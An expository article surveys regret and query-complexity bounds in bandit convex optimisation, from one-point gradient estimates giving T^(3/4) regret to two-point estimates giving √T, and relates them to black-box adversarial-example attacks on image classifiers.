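# Regret and query bounds in bandit convex optimisation, and their use in black-box attacks on machine-learning models

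## Attacking a model through its outputs as an optimisation problem

Bandit convex optimisation is the study of minimising convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) functions when each query returns only the function's value at one point. In a black-box attack on a machine-learning model, an attacker who can only submit inputs and read outputs searches for a small change to an input that makes the model err. Both problems involve finding a low point of an unknown function with a limited number of queries. Theorists have proved how many queries this takes in the worst case for several classes of function, and attack researchers have counted how many their methods use on real classifiers. Comparing these results requires writing the attack as a minimisation problem and translating regret, the quantity in most of the theorems, into a number of queries.

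An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. The best-known one comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, a neural network that sorts images into the classes of the ImageNet dataset, correctly labelled a photograph of a panda with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues then moved each pixel value up or down by 0.007, the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. A person sees no difference, but they report that GoogLeNet labelled the new picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

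Goodfellow and colleagues moved each pixel in the direction that raised the network's error, which they read off the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to every pixel. They explain why such a tiny change works with a short calculation. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of d pixel values, with weights of average size m. Moving every pixel by ρ, in the direction of its weight's sign, shifts the score by ρ·m·d, which grows with d although no pixel has moved by more than ρ. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) gives d = 268,203 for Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier. With ρ = 0.007, the shift is nearly 1,900 times the average weight. If the weights are all the same size, random signs would typically give a shift of about ρ·m·√d, which is less than four times the average weight. The size of the shift therefore depends almost entirely on choosing the right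 direction for each pixel, which a black-box attacker does not know.

This is a hypothesis about neural networks, because they are not weighted sums. The evidence for it is that the one-step attack works widely. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues changed pixels by a much larger amount, 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a maxout network (a type of neural network) misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits.

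### The margin loss

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, set the problem out in the form that most of the attack literature shares. Let x be an image with d pixel values between 0 and 1, let y be its true class, and let f_k(z) be the classifier's score for class k on an input z. The classifier outputs whichever class has the highest score. The margin loss is the true class's score minus the best score among the other classes:

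ℓ(z) = f_y(z) − max over k ≠ y of f_k(z)

The attacker's problem is then to

minimise ℓ(z) subject to ‖z − x‖ ≤ ρ and z in [0, 1]^d.

The attack succeeds once ℓ(z) falls below zero, because a wrong class then scores higher than the right one. The panda's confidences bound its margin loss before and after the attack. At the start "panda" had 0.577, so no other class could have more than 0.423, and the loss was at least 0.154. Afterwards "gibbon" had 0.993, which left at most 0.007 for "panda", so the loss was at most −0.986.

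The perturbation budget ρ limits how much the attacker may change the image. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no pixel may change by more than ρ, while under the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length of the whole change may not exceed ρ. Under both norms the permitted images form a convex set, so any weighted average of two permitted images is also permitted. A targeted attack, in which the attacker wants one particular wrong class, uses a different loss under the same constraints.

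Others formulate the same problem with different objectives. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry maximise the classifier's training loss over the ball. Lattimore, in his book on the theory, *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2025), minimises the similarity between the classifier's outputs on the altered and original pictures. He lists the attack with soufflé baking and retail pricing as a natural fit for optimisation from function values, but acknowledges that many of his applications are "aspirational rather than truly practical".

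An attacker only needs a point in the ball with loss below zero, not the minimum. If the lowest loss in the ball is −m, every point in the ball whose loss is less than m above that minimum is an adversarial example, so m sets how accurate the search has to be. The margin is wide for the panda, where any permitted image with a loss within 0.98 of the minimum would work. If the lowest loss in the ball is positive, no number of queries will find an adversarial example there.

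### What the attacker can see

In the white-box case, the attacker has full access to the network, so they can compute the gradient of the loss directly and step along it, projecting the image back into the ball whenever it leaves. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry note that a few gradient steps often suffice.

In a score-based attack, the attacker sees the class probabilities or the raw scores behind them (the logits), and can therefore compute ℓ(z) exactly for any submitted image, but not its gradient. Methods that optimise using only function values are called zeroth-order methods. In a label-only attack, the attacker sees only the winning class, so each query reveals just the sign of the margin loss, which is one bit. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) argued in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* that real systems are often more restrictive than the usual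 black-box model, and separately treated a cap on queries, partial information about the output, and access to labels only.

OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) illustrates what an attacker loses when a model returns only a label. If the output is "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat", a slight change to the image slightly changes the percentages, which shows the attacker how to change the image further. If the output is just "airplane", the same change usually leaves it unaltered. Hiding the percentages doesn't make the classifier more robust, because it still misclassifies the same images. The attacker has less information, but may recover it by training a substitute model, attacking that model with gradients, and trying the resulting images on the target.

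### Convexity and three related properties

The theorems need assumptions about the function, because one value of an arbitrary function gives no information about its values elsewhere. The theorems mainly use four properties. In the formulas, u and v are any two points of the domain, ∇f(u) is the gradient at u, and ⟨a, b⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the entrywise products.

- A function is **convex** if the straight line between any two points of its graph never passes below the graph: f(λu + (1−λ)v) ≤ λf(u) + (1−λ)f(v) for all λ between 0 and 1.
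- It is **Lipschitz** with constant L if it changes by at most L per unit of distance: |f(u) − f(v)| ≤ L‖u − v‖.
- It is **smooth** with constant β if a parabola-shaped bowl of fixed curvature, touching the graph at u, lies on or above it everywhere: f(v) ≤ f(u) + ⟨∇f(u), v − u⟩ + (β/2)‖v − u‖². For convex functions this amounts to a gradient that changes at a bounded rate.
- It is **strongly convex** with constant α if a bowl of that kind lies on or below the graph: f(v) ≥ f(u) + ⟨∇f(u), v − u⟩ + (α/2)‖v − u‖².

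On the real line, |u| is convex and Lipschitz, but it is not smooth because it has a kink at zero, and it is not strongly convex because it is linear on either side. The function ½u² is both smooth and strongly convex, with both constants equal to 1. Any local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum. The margin loss of a neural network is not convex in general, so the guarantees below hold exactly only for an idealised attack.

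### Regret, simple regret and query complexity

Bandit problems take their name from the slot machine, the "one-armed bandit". A gambler in front of several machines learns a machine's payoff only by playing it. In the convex version the machines become the points of a convex set. In each of T rounds a learner picks a point x_t, and the environment returns the value f_t(x_t) of that round's loss, possibly with noise. The regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single point in hindsight:

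R(T) = [f_1(x_1) + … + f_T(x_T)] − min over u of [f_1(u) + … + f_T(u)]

The theory covers two settings, which differ in how the losses may change from round to round. In the stochastic setting, the loss f is fixed and the learner observes its values with zero-mean random noise. In the adversarial setting, the losses f_1, …, f_T can be any sequence from the permitted class. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, compare the adversarial setting to a rigged casino whose owner sets every machine's payoff in every round, perhaps maliciously. A learner that can handle the rigged casino can also handle an honest one, so upper bounds from the adversarial setting carry over to the stochastic setting.

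The adversary in "adversarial example" is the person searching for a misclassified image, but in the "adversarial setting" of bandit optimisation it is the environment, and the attacker is the learner. Attacking an unchanging classifier is a stochastic problem, and an easy kind if the classifier is deterministic, because then there is no noise.

When the loss is fixed, it makes sense to judge the learner by its final point instead of by all the points it queried. The simple regret of a final point x̂ is f(x̂) − min f. The query complexity is the number of function values the learner needs before the simple regret is at most ε. Attack papers report a similar quantity, the number of queries made before the loss crosses zero.

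### From a regret bound to a number of queries

On a fixed convex loss, any method with small regret is also a good optimiser. The trick is to return the average of all the points queried, x̄ = (x_1 + … + x_T)/T, which lies in the permitted set because the set is convex. By convexity (Jensen's inequality) the loss at the average is at most the average of the losses:

f(x̄) ≤ [f(x_1) + … + f(x_T)]/T

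Subtracting min f from both sides shows that the simple regret of x̄ is at most R(T)/T. If the bound on the regret holds in expectation, so does this one.

Now suppose a theorem guarantees R(T) ≤ A·T^p, with p between 0 and 1. The simple regret is then at most A·T^(p−1), and this is no larger than ε as soon as

T ≥ (A/ε)^(1/(1−p)).

The exponent is 4 for p = 3/4 and 2 for p = 1/2, so the number of queries grows as ε^(−4) and ε^(−2) respectively. With A = 1 and ε = 0.01, a bound of T^(3/4) gives a hundred million queries and a bound of T^(1/2) gives ten thousand. Halving ε multiplies the first count by 16 and the second by 4. A is raised to the same power, and it usually grows with the dimension d. If A is proportional to d and p = 1/2, the count grows as d²/ε², which is a serious problem for images because their dimension is large.

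A bound in expectation still allows individual runs to do badly, so Lattimore repeats the run. If each run is long enough that its expected average regret is at most ε/4, it has at least an even chance of ending within ε/2 of the minimum. With eight independent runs, the probability that at least one does so is above 99%. Identifying a good run takes further queries when the values are noisy. An attacker facing a deterministic classifier can submit each run's final image and check the output.

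### Why a good optimiser can have large regret

Low simple regret does not imply low average regret. A method can query terrible points throughout and still return an excellent one, and sometimes the terrible points are the ones worth querying. Shamir (2012), in *On the Complexity of Bandit and Derivative-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization*, compared the two kinds of regret for strongly convex quadratic functions with noisy values. Up to constants, the best achievable simple regret is d²/T, provided the minimum is not too close to the edge of the region where queries are allowed, and the best achievable average regret, R(T)/T, is d/√T. Reaching accuracy ε therefore takes about d²/ε queries, but converting the regret bound gives d²/ε², which is 100 times too many at ε = 0.01.

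A one-dimensional version of Shamir's construction shows where the gap comes from. Let f(u) = ½u² − eu, where e is either 0.1 or −0.1 and the learner must find out which. The minimum is at u = e. At any point u the two candidate functions differ by 0.2·|u|, which is 0.02 at u = 0.1 and 0.2 at u = 1. The number of queries needed to tell two values apart through noise of a fixed size is proportional to one over the squared difference, so a query at u = 1 is about a hundred times more informative than one at u = 0.1. But the loss at u = 1 is at least 0.4 above the minimum. An optimiser can ignore this excess loss, but a learner minimising regret incurs it on every such query, and so has to stay near the minimum, where the values carry little information.

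The gap between simple regret and average regret depends on the class of functions. For smooth and strongly convex functions, Shamir proved that both have the same best rate, d/√T, by building functions on which distant queries are no more informative than near ones. The survey *Derivative-free optimization methods* (2019) reports another proven gap, for logistic regression. *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) proves that, with finitely many options instead of a continuum, lowering the guaranteed cumulative regret raises the simple regret that the learner must accept.

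Converting an upper bound on regret gives a number of queries that is enough for an attack on a convex loss, though it may be far more than necessary. Proving that an attacker needs many queries requires a lower bound on simple regret, because a lower bound on regret is not enough.

Regret is the natural measure when each query has its own consequences. Lattimore's example is a retailer who learns what customers will pay by quoting prices, and who loses money immediately with each bad quote. For an attacker, however, an image that still comes back as "panda" with near-certainty uses one query, the same as an image that almost crosses the decision boundary. The attacker would therefore submit a hundred hopeless images if that avoided having to submit a thousand promising ones.

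## Gradient descent from one function value per round and the T^(3/4) bound

A white-box attacker lowers the loss by gradient descent. The same method works in the online problem if the learner sees each round's full loss function after playing. Zinkevich proved in 2003 that its regret is then at most D·G·√T, where D is the diameter of the permitted set and G is the maximum gradient length. A bandit learner sees only one number per round. Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan (2004), in *Online convex optimization in the bandit setting*, kept gradient descent but replaced the gradient with a random vector computed from that number. Their regret on convex Lipschitz losses grows as T^(3/4) instead of √T. Robert Kleinberg independently reached the same exponent with a very similar algorithm, within a month of their result.

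### A gradient estimate from one value

Estimating a gradient in d dimensions normally takes d + 1 function values, one at the point itself and one a small step away along each axis. In the adversarial setting, the loss may change before the learner can read a second value, so the learner has to estimate the gradient from a single value.

The slope of f(x) = x² at x = 1 is 2. To estimate it from one function value, we toss a coin and query either 1.1 or 0.9, then divide the value by the step size, δ = 0.1, and give it the sign of the step. The estimate is 1.21/0.1 = 12.1 for a step to the right and −0.81/0.1 = −8.1 for a step to the left. Both are far from 2, but their average is exactly 2. For a general function, the average is [f(x+δ) − f(x−δ)]/(2δ), the slope of the line through the points on the graph at x−δ and x+δ.

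In d dimensions the coin toss becomes a vector u drawn uniformly from the unit sphere, and the one-point estimate is

g = (d/δ)·f(x + δu)·u.

The factor d compensates for sampling f in only one direction. If f(x) = a + ⟨b, x⟩, the terms of f(x + δu) that do not depend on u average to zero when multiplied by u, because u and −u are equally likely. The remaining term, δ⟨b, u⟩u, averages to δb/d, since a random unit vector has on average 1/d of its squared length along any given axis. Multiplying by d/δ gives b, the gradient of f.

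For a curved function, g is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of a slightly blurred function. Let f̂(x) be the average of f(x + δv) over v drawn uniformly from the unit ball. The smoothing lemma of Flaxman and colleagues is

∇f̂(x) = average over u of (d/δ)·f(x + δu)·u.

This is because when the ball of radius δ around x moves a tiny distance in some direction, it gains a thin sliver at the front and loses one at the back, so the integral of f over the ball changes only through the values of f on the surface. Each piece of surface counts in proportion to how directly it faces the direction of travel. By the divergence theorem, the gradient of the integral over the ball equals the integral of f(x + δu)·u over the sphere. Dividing both sides by the ball's volume gives ∇f̂(x) on the left. On the right, it gives the average of f(x + δu)·u times the ratio of surface area to volume, which is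 d/δ.

The proof does not use the derivative of f, so f may have kinks. For example, |x| has no slope at zero, but its smoothed version does. That version equals x²/(2δ) + δ/2 for x between −δ and δ, so its slope at zero is 0. Smoothing also raises the value at zero from 0 to δ/2. In general, if f is Lipschitz with constant L, then f̂ differs from f by at most δL, because it averages values of f at points at most δ away.

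Flaxman and colleagues credit Granichin and Spall with earlier one-point estimates. Spall's estimate divides the function value by each coordinate of a random perturbation, and his analysis assumes a fixed, three-times differentiable loss observed with noise. Flaxman and colleagues added a proof that one value per round is enough when an adversary picks the losses.

### Bandit gradient descent

Let K be the permitted set. It contains a ball of radius r around the origin and lies inside a ball of radius R. The losses on K lie between −C and C. In an attack with an ℓ2 budget of ρ, the origin is the unaltered image and r = R = ρ, if we ignore the limits on pixel values. With an ℓ∞ budget of ρ, K is a cube with r = ρ and R = ρ√d.

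The algorithm keeps a base point y_t and queries a point x_t close to it:

1. Start at y_1 = 0.
2. In round t, draw u_t uniformly from the unit sphere and query x_t = y_t + δu_t.
3. From the observed loss, compute g_t = (d/δ)·f_t(x_t)·u_t.
4. Move to y_t − ηg_t, where η is the step size, and project the result onto (1−γ)K, a copy of K shrunk towards the origin by a fraction γ. The projected point is y_{t+1}.

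Shrinking K to (1−γ)K keeps the queries inside K. If y_t lay on the edge of K, about half of the possible queries would fall outside. The ball of radius γr around any point of (1−γ)K lies entirely in K, so every query stays in K if δ ≤ γr. The shrinking makes the best available point slightly worse. If z is the best point in K, then (1−γ)z is in the shrunken set, and by convexity its loss is at most (1−γ)f_t(z) + γf_t(0), which exceeds f_t(z) by at most 2γC per round.

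When the loss is positive, step 4 always moves the base point directly away from the point just queried, even if the loss there was low. The move is larger after a high loss than after a low one, and only this difference in size gives information about the slope. Most of the movement is noise that cancels over many rounds.

Earlier bandit algorithms for linear losses explored in separate rounds. This algorithm explores a little in every round, so the learner always incurs the loss at x_t rather than at y_t.

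### Deriving the exponent

The regret bound for gradient descent survives when random vectors replace the gradients, provided that they are right on average. Let z now be the best fixed point in the shrunken set for the smoothed losses. Projecting onto a convex set that contains z cannot increase the distance to z, so

‖y_{t+1} − z‖² ≤ ‖y_t − z‖² − 2η⟨g_t, y_t − z⟩ + η²‖g_t‖².

The expected value of g_t is ∇f̂_t(y_t), by the smoothing lemma. Because f̂_t is convex, ⟨∇f̂_t(y_t), y_t − z⟩ is at least f̂_t(y_t) − f̂_t(z), the round's regret on the smoothed loss. A round with large regret therefore brings the base point closer to z on average, apart from the term η²‖g_t‖². Summing over T rounds cancels all the distances except the first, which is at most R. If every estimate has length at most G, the expected regret on the smoothed losses is at most R²/(2η) + ηG²T/2. Setting η = R/(G√T) makes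 this bound RG√T.

Zinkevich's regret bound, RG√T, still applies, but the maximum gradient length G is much larger. A Lipschitz loss has gradients of length at most L, while the one-point estimate can be as long as dC/δ. The regret on the smoothed losses is therefore at most RdC√T/δ.

Several smaller costs come on top. Replacing f̂_t by f_t costs δL per round at the base point and another δL at the comparison point, and querying x_t instead of y_t costs a third δL. The shrunken set adds 2γC. Altogether,

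expected regret ≤ RdC√T/δ + 3δLT + 2γCT.

A small δ makes the first term large and a large δ makes the second large. Setting γ = δ/r, the smallest value that keeps the queries inside K, and choosing δ to balance the terms gives δ = T^(−1/4)·√(RdC/(3(L + C/r))) and

expected regret ≤ 2·√(3RdC(L + C/r))·T^(3/4).

With everything but d and T held fixed, this is √d·T^(3/4).

If r, R, C and L all equal 1 and d = 10, the bound on average regret is 15.5/T^(1/4). The losses then range over [−1, 1], and the bound is about 0.49 after a million rounds and 0.155 after a hundred million. A learner that ignores all feedback and stays at the centre has an average regret of at most 1, because every point of K is within distance 1 of the centre and L = 1. The bound falls below 1 only after 57,600 rounds, and it takes nearly six trillion rounds to reach 0.01.

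With a million rounds, the best radius is about 0.04, so a single gradient estimate can have length 245, while the gradient itself has length at most 1. A radius ten times smaller or larger raises the bound on average regret from 0.49 to about 2.5, which is more than the largest possible average regret.

The published version of the proof also covers an adaptive adversary, who picks each loss after seeing the learner's earlier queries. The proof still holds because the learner draws a fresh u_t every round, independent of everything the adversary has seen.

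### Bounded losses without a Lipschitz constant

A convex function that stays between −C and C can still be extremely steep, but only near the edge of K. Suppose that it rose faster than 2C/(γr) per unit of distance somewhere in the shrunken set. Convexity would keep it rising at least that fast in the same direction, and there is room to go a further γr before leaving K, so the function would climb by more than 2C. That is impossible. The number 2C/(γr) can therefore stand in for the Lipschitz constant, and the bound becomes

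expected regret ≤ RdC√T/δ + 6CTδ/(γr) + 2γCT.

Increasing the shrinkage γ keeps the learner further from the steep region, but also further from the minimum if the minimum lies there. The best compromise sets δ proportional to T^(−1/3) and γ to T^(−1/6), so all three terms grow as T^(5/6). Flaxman and colleagues state the bound as 3C(dR/r)^(1/3)·T^(5/6), but their proof gives a leading constant of 3·12^(1/3), about 6.9, rather than 3. With the constant from the proof and the same example values, the bound on average regret is 1.48 after a million rounds and 0.69 after a hundred million.

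### Sets that are not round

Both bounds get worse when K is thin. If K is a thousand times narrower in one direction than in the others, r is a thousand times smaller than R. The Lipschitz bound contains C/r under a square root, so it can grow by a factor of about 32. The number of rounds needed for a given accuracy can then grow by a factor of a million.

The remedy is to stretch K before starting. An affine change of coordinates can put any convex body into nearly isotropic position, in which it contains the unit ball and fits in a ball of radius 1.01d. The algorithm then runs in the new coordinates, where the Lipschitz constant is at most LR. Substituting these values, Flaxman and colleagues get a bound of

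6d·(√(CLR) + C)·T^(3/4).

The bound no longer depends on the thinness r, but its dependence on d has increased from d^(1/2) to d because the outer radius is now about d. For losses that are only bounded, the same substitution changes d^(1/3) to d^(2/3), which the paper rounds up to d. Computing the change of coordinates takes time of order d⁴, up to logarithmic factors, but requires no queries to the loss.

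The sets that matter for attacks don't need to be stretched. An ℓ2 ball is already round, so the bound keeps its factor of √d. A cube's corners are √d times further from the centre than its faces, so without stretching, the bound grows as d^(3/4), which is still less than d.

### Kleinberg's phases

Kleinberg, in *Nearly Tight Bounds for the Continuum-Armed Bandit Problem*, also adapts Zinkevich's gradient descent, but his estimate is closer to the ordinary finite-difference method. He divides the rounds into phases of d + 1 and queries a different point around the base point in each round of a phase. He then fits the unique affine function through the observed values and steps down its slope. Since the losses can change within a phase, the learner visits the points in random order. An adversary who knew the order could raise the loss whenever a particular point came up, creating a false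 slope.

Kleinberg's regret bound is of order d³·T^(3/4), for a set in isotropic position and losses with bounded second derivatives. He called the analysis by Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan superior to his own because it needs fewer smoothness assumptions and gives a tighter bound. Flaxman and colleagues observed that each of his phases amounts to d + 1 of their one-point estimates, and that one random query per phase should be enough.

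Kleinberg also explains why convexity is worth assuming. Suppose a fixed loss is zero everywhere except in one of the 2^d orthants (the regions into which the coordinate axes divide the space), where it dips below zero. Every query outside that orthant returns zero, so the learner can only search the orthants one by one, and its regret grows at least as fast as 2^d, however smooth the loss is. If the losses are convex, the regret can be kept polynomial in d.

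### Smooth losses

The T^(3/4) rate assumes that smoothing shifts the loss by δL, which is true at a kink. If the loss is smooth with constant β, the shift is much smaller. Near x the function is a linear part plus a remainder of at most (β/2)·(distance)². The linear part averages to zero over a ball centred at x, which leaves

0 ≤ f̂(x) − f(x) ≤ βδ²/2.

Querying x_t rather than y_t also adds at most βδ²/2 to the loss on average, for the same reason. Ignoring the edge of K, the regret is at most RdC√T/δ + βδ²T. Choosing δ to balance the two terms gives regret of order (dT)^(2/3). The best radius shrinks only as T^(−1/6), compared with T^(−1/4) before, so the estimates are less noisy. With R = C = β = 1 and d = 10, the bound on average regret after a million rounds is about 0.09, compared with 0.35 for the Lipschitz bound without its edge term.

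Shrinking the set still adds 2γCT to the regret, however. Because γ must be at least δ/r, this edge term is still proportional to δ and would bring back T^(3/4) no matter how smooth the losses are. Saha and Tewari solved this in *Improved Regret Guarantees for Online Smooth Convex Optimization with Bandit Feedback* (2011) with a self-concordant barrier, a function on the interior of K that rises to infinity at the edge. The barrier's curvature at each point defines an ellipsoid around that point that always lies inside K and flattens near the edge. Sampling from the ellipsoid's surface instead of a sphere lets the base point approach the edge without any query leaving K. This gives a regret bound of T^(2/3), up to constants and logarithmic factors.

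For linear losses, f̂ equals f, so a larger radius adds no bias. Abernethy, Hazan and Rakhlin had already used the ellipsoids to get √T regret efficiently in that case.

### Smooth and strongly convex losses

*Bandit Convex Optimization: Towards Tight Bounds* (Hazan and Levy, 2014) reduced the regret bound to √T, up to a logarithmic factor, for losses that are both β-smooth and α-strongly convex. An earlier √T result by Agarwal, Dekel and Xiao applied only to unconstrained problems.

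Bandit gradient descent queries at the same distance δ from the base point in every round, whereas Hazan and Levy shrink the distance over time. Their query is x_t = y_t + B_t·u_t, where the matrix B_t combines the barrier's ellipsoid with a term that grows with t, so that the query is never further than 1/√(ηαt) from the base point y_t. A shorter distance makes the gradient estimate larger and noisier, which would normally cancel the gain. Strong convexity prevents this because the next base point minimises a sum that includes a quadratic term of curvature α for every past round. By round t, these terms have a total curvature of αt, so a noisy gradient moves the minimiser less. The two effects offset each other exactly, so noise adds at most 2η(dC)² per round at any distance.

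The cost of exploring, meanwhile, is β times the squared radius, which is at most β/(ηαt) in round t. Over T rounds these costs add up to about (β/(ηα))·ln T, whereas a fixed radius would cost a multiple of T. Choosing η to balance exploration against noise gives an expected regret of about

4dC·√((ν + 2β/α)·T·ln T),

plus terms that do not grow with T. Here ν is a number that depends on the barrier. It is of order d at worst, which makes the regret d^(3/2)·√T, but many sets have a much smaller ν. Since Shamir's lower bound for this class also grows as √T, only the logarithm and the dependence on the other constants were left to improve.

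With ν, α, β and C all equal to 1 and d = 10, Hazan and Levy's bound has the better exponent but is smaller than the bound for smooth losses only after more than a billion rounds. After a million rounds, its bound on average regret is about 0.26, three times the 0.09 calculated above for smooth losses.

The table converts the rates into query counts for a fixed loss, using the averaging argument and the formula T ≥ (A/ε)^(1/(1−p)). The counts are for a round set, meaning that neither R/r nor ν grows with d, and they omit constants and logarithms.

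| Losses | Regret | Queries for accuracy ε |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | d^(1/3)·T^(5/6) | d²/ε⁶ |
| Lipschitz | d^(1/2)·T^(3/4) | d²/ε⁴ |
| Smooth | d^(2/3)·T^(2/3) | d²/ε³ |
| Smooth and strongly convex | d·T^(1/2) | d²/ε² |

Stronger assumptions reduce the power of 1/ε but do not change the factor of d², so doubling the dimension quadruples the count in every row. The dimension enters these derivations only through the size of the one-point estimate, which contributes a term proportional to d/√T to the average regret.

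### The limits of bias and variance

All of these proofs use only two facts about the estimator. One is how far smoothing moves the loss, which is the bias, and the other is how large the estimate can be, which bounds the variance. In *(Bandit) Convex Optimization with Biased Noisy Gradient Oracles*, Hu, Prashanth L.A. and colleagues (2016) asked how good a rate can be proved from those two facts alone.

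They replace the estimator with an abstract oracle. The learner submits a point and a radius δ, and the oracle returns a random vector whose bias is at most C₁δ^p and whose variance is at most C₂δ^(−q). For smooth convex losses, they show that mirror descent (a generalisation of gradient descent) reaches a simple regret of order T^(−p/(2p+q)). They also prove that no algorithm can do better against every oracle that satisfies these bounds. The one-point estimator has q = 2, so the simple regret is T^(−1/4) with p = 1 and T^(−1/3) with p = 2, the value for smooth losses. Multiplying by T recovers the rates T^(3/4) and T^(2/3).

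A rough calculation explains the lower bound. Suppose two functions on the line have minima far apart, and their slopes differ by about ε between those minima. To get within about ε of the minimum, the learner must determine which function it has. A worst-case oracle uses its permitted bias to hide the difference, so a query with C₁δ^p larger than ε gives no information. The learner therefore needs a radius δ of at most about ε^(1/p), where the variance is at least about ε^(−q/p). Distinguishing two slopes that differ by ε then takes about ε^(−q/p)/ε² queries. This is ε^(−3) for p = q = 2 and ε^(−4) for p = 1 and q = 2, matching the table.

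Simple regret of T^(−1/2) would require q = 0, meaning that the variance stays bounded as the radius shrinks. With q = 2, no finite p gives this rate. Strong convexity changes the exponent in the upper bound to p/(p+q), which is 1/2 for p = q = 2, consistent with Hazan and Levy's result.

Hu and colleagues note that their theorem rules out only proofs that rely on the oracle model. A real one-point estimator is not chosen adversarially, and it has structure that the model leaves out. Getting √T regret for smooth convex losses therefore requires using a finer property of the estimator or a different method. Other methods reach √T without smoothness or strong convexity, including the one in *Adversarial Bandit Convex Optimization with d^(3/2)√n Regret* (2026), where n is the number of rounds.

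The theorem also casts doubt on the regret of T^(5/8) for smooth losses that Dekel, Eldan and Koren claimed in *Bandit Smooth Convex Optimization* (2015). Hu and colleagues object that the proof uses only the δ² bias and the δ^(−2) variance, which cannot give a bound below T^(2/3). If they have read the proof correctly, it contains an error. The rate itself could still be achievable, because T^(5/8) is well above √T.

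The variance grows as the radius shrinks because the estimate multiplies the whole function value by d/δ, even though only the change in value carries information about the slope. This happens even without noise, so an attacker who queries a deterministic classifier this way has the same problem. Flaxman and colleagues mention that subtracting the previous round's value before multiplying might improve the estimate when losses change slowly. In the example of x² at x = 1, subtracting the base-point value of 1 changes the two possible estimates from 12.1 and −8.1 to 2.1 and 1.9.

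## Two function values per round

If the learner can evaluate the same loss twice in a round, it can build the gradient estimate from the difference between the two values instead of from a whole function value. The learner queries x + δu and x − δu, on opposite sides of the base point, and computes the two-point estimate

g = (d/2δ)·(f(x + δu) − f(x − δu))·u.

This is the average of two one-point estimates, one for the direction u and one for −u. Both directions are equally likely, so the expected value is still ∇f̂(x), the gradient of the smoothed loss. But the two points are only 2δ apart, so the values of a Lipschitz loss differ by at most 2δL, and therefore

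‖g‖ ≤ (d/2δ)·2δL = dL.

The radius δ cancels, unlike in the one-point limit of dC/δ.

The function x² at x = 1, where the slope is 2, shows the difference:

| δ | One-point estimate, step right | One-point estimate, step left | Two-point estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.1 | −8.1 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 102.01 | −98.01 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 1,002.001 | −998.001 | 2 |

The one-point estimates average to 2 in every row but get further apart as the radius shrinks. The two-point estimate is exactly 2 each time because the curvature of x² raises both function values equally, so its effect cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

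In more than one dimension, the estimate is still random because the two values give only the slope along u. For example, the gradient of f(x, y) = x² + y² at the point (1, 0) is (2, 0). If u makes an angle θ with the gradient, the estimate is 4·cos θ·u for any radius. It ranges from the zero vector to (4, 0) and averages to (2, 0).

### From T^(3/4) to √T

In *Optimal Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Multi-Point Bandit Feedback* (2010), Agarwal, Dekel and Xiao used this estimate in bandit gradient descent and kept the rest of the algorithm unchanged. Their learner plays both points and incurs the average of the two losses.

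The regret bound for gradient descent with random gradients, RG√T, now holds with G = dL. Smoothing and querying away from the base point still add 3δLT to the regret, and keeping the queries inside K adds δRLT/r. A small δ no longer increases the length of the gradient estimates, so Agarwal and colleagues set δ = (ln T)/T, which reduces the sum of these added terms to L(3 + R/r)·ln T. With a step size of 1/√T, they state the main term as (d²L² + R²)√T. A step size of R/(dL√T) gives RdL√T instead.

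If r, R, C and L all equal 1 and d = 10, as in the earlier example, the two-point bound on average regret is about 0.01 after a million rounds, which take two million queries. The one-point bound was 0.49 after the same number of rounds and reached 0.01 only after nearly six trillion.

The gain is even larger for strongly convex losses. With one value per round, no algorithm can guarantee regret below order √T, even if the losses are also smooth. Agarwal and colleagues get regret of order (d²L²/α)·ln T from two values, without assuming smoothness. Strong convexity lets the step size shrink as 1/(αt), so the noise in round t adds at most d²L²/(2αt) to the regret, and the sum of these terms grows as ln T. Hazan and Levy could not benefit from shrinking steps, because the norm of their one-point estimates grew as the steps shrank.

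Agarwal and colleagues also analysed d + 1 queries per round, which are enough to estimate the whole gradient deterministically. For smooth losses, this achieves the regret bounds of a learner who sees the full loss function, even if the adversary chooses each loss after seeing the queries. With one query per round, no learner can guarantee sublinear regret against such an adversary. On the interval [0, 1], the adversary can respond to each query x_t with the loss z − x_t in every round, or with x_t − z in every round, where z is the point being evaluated. The learner observes zero either way, so it cannot tell which end of the interval is better.

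### Reducing the factor d² to d

With a regret of RdL√T, reaching accuracy ε on a fixed convex loss takes on the order of d²/ε² queries. Nesterov (2011; journal version with Spokoiny, 2017) found the same dependence on d for noisy problems in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, using Gaussian random directions instead of unit vectors. A learner who sees noisy gradients needs about 1/ε² rounds, so in both results, having only function values increases the number of rounds by a factor of d².

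That factor comes from a loose step in the proof. The regret bound depends on the average squared length of the estimate, but the proof replaces this average with the maximum, d²L². The estimate reaches its maximum length only if u points along the steepest direction, which is rare in high dimensions. For a linear loss with gradient b, the estimate is d⟨b, u⟩u and its squared length is d²⟨b, u⟩². Since ⟨b, u⟩² averages to ‖b‖²/d, the average squared length is d‖b‖², which is at most dL². Using dL² in place of d²L² reduces the regret bound to RL√(dT) and the query count to d/ε².

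Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, proved this rate for smooth losses, which are nearly linear within a small enough radius. They used a one-sided estimate, (d/δ)·(f(x + δu) − f(x))·u, which compares a nearby point with the base point. This estimate fails at kinks. For the function ‖x‖ at the origin, the value is 0 at the base point and δ at every point a distance δ away, so the difference is δ in every direction. The estimate therefore always has length d, so its average squared length is d².

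Duchi and colleagues avoided kinks by adding a second random displacement. They moved the base point at random, then took the difference over a much smaller distance, so a kink rarely fell between the two queries. This gave the same rate with an extra factor of √(log d), which they did not know how to remove.

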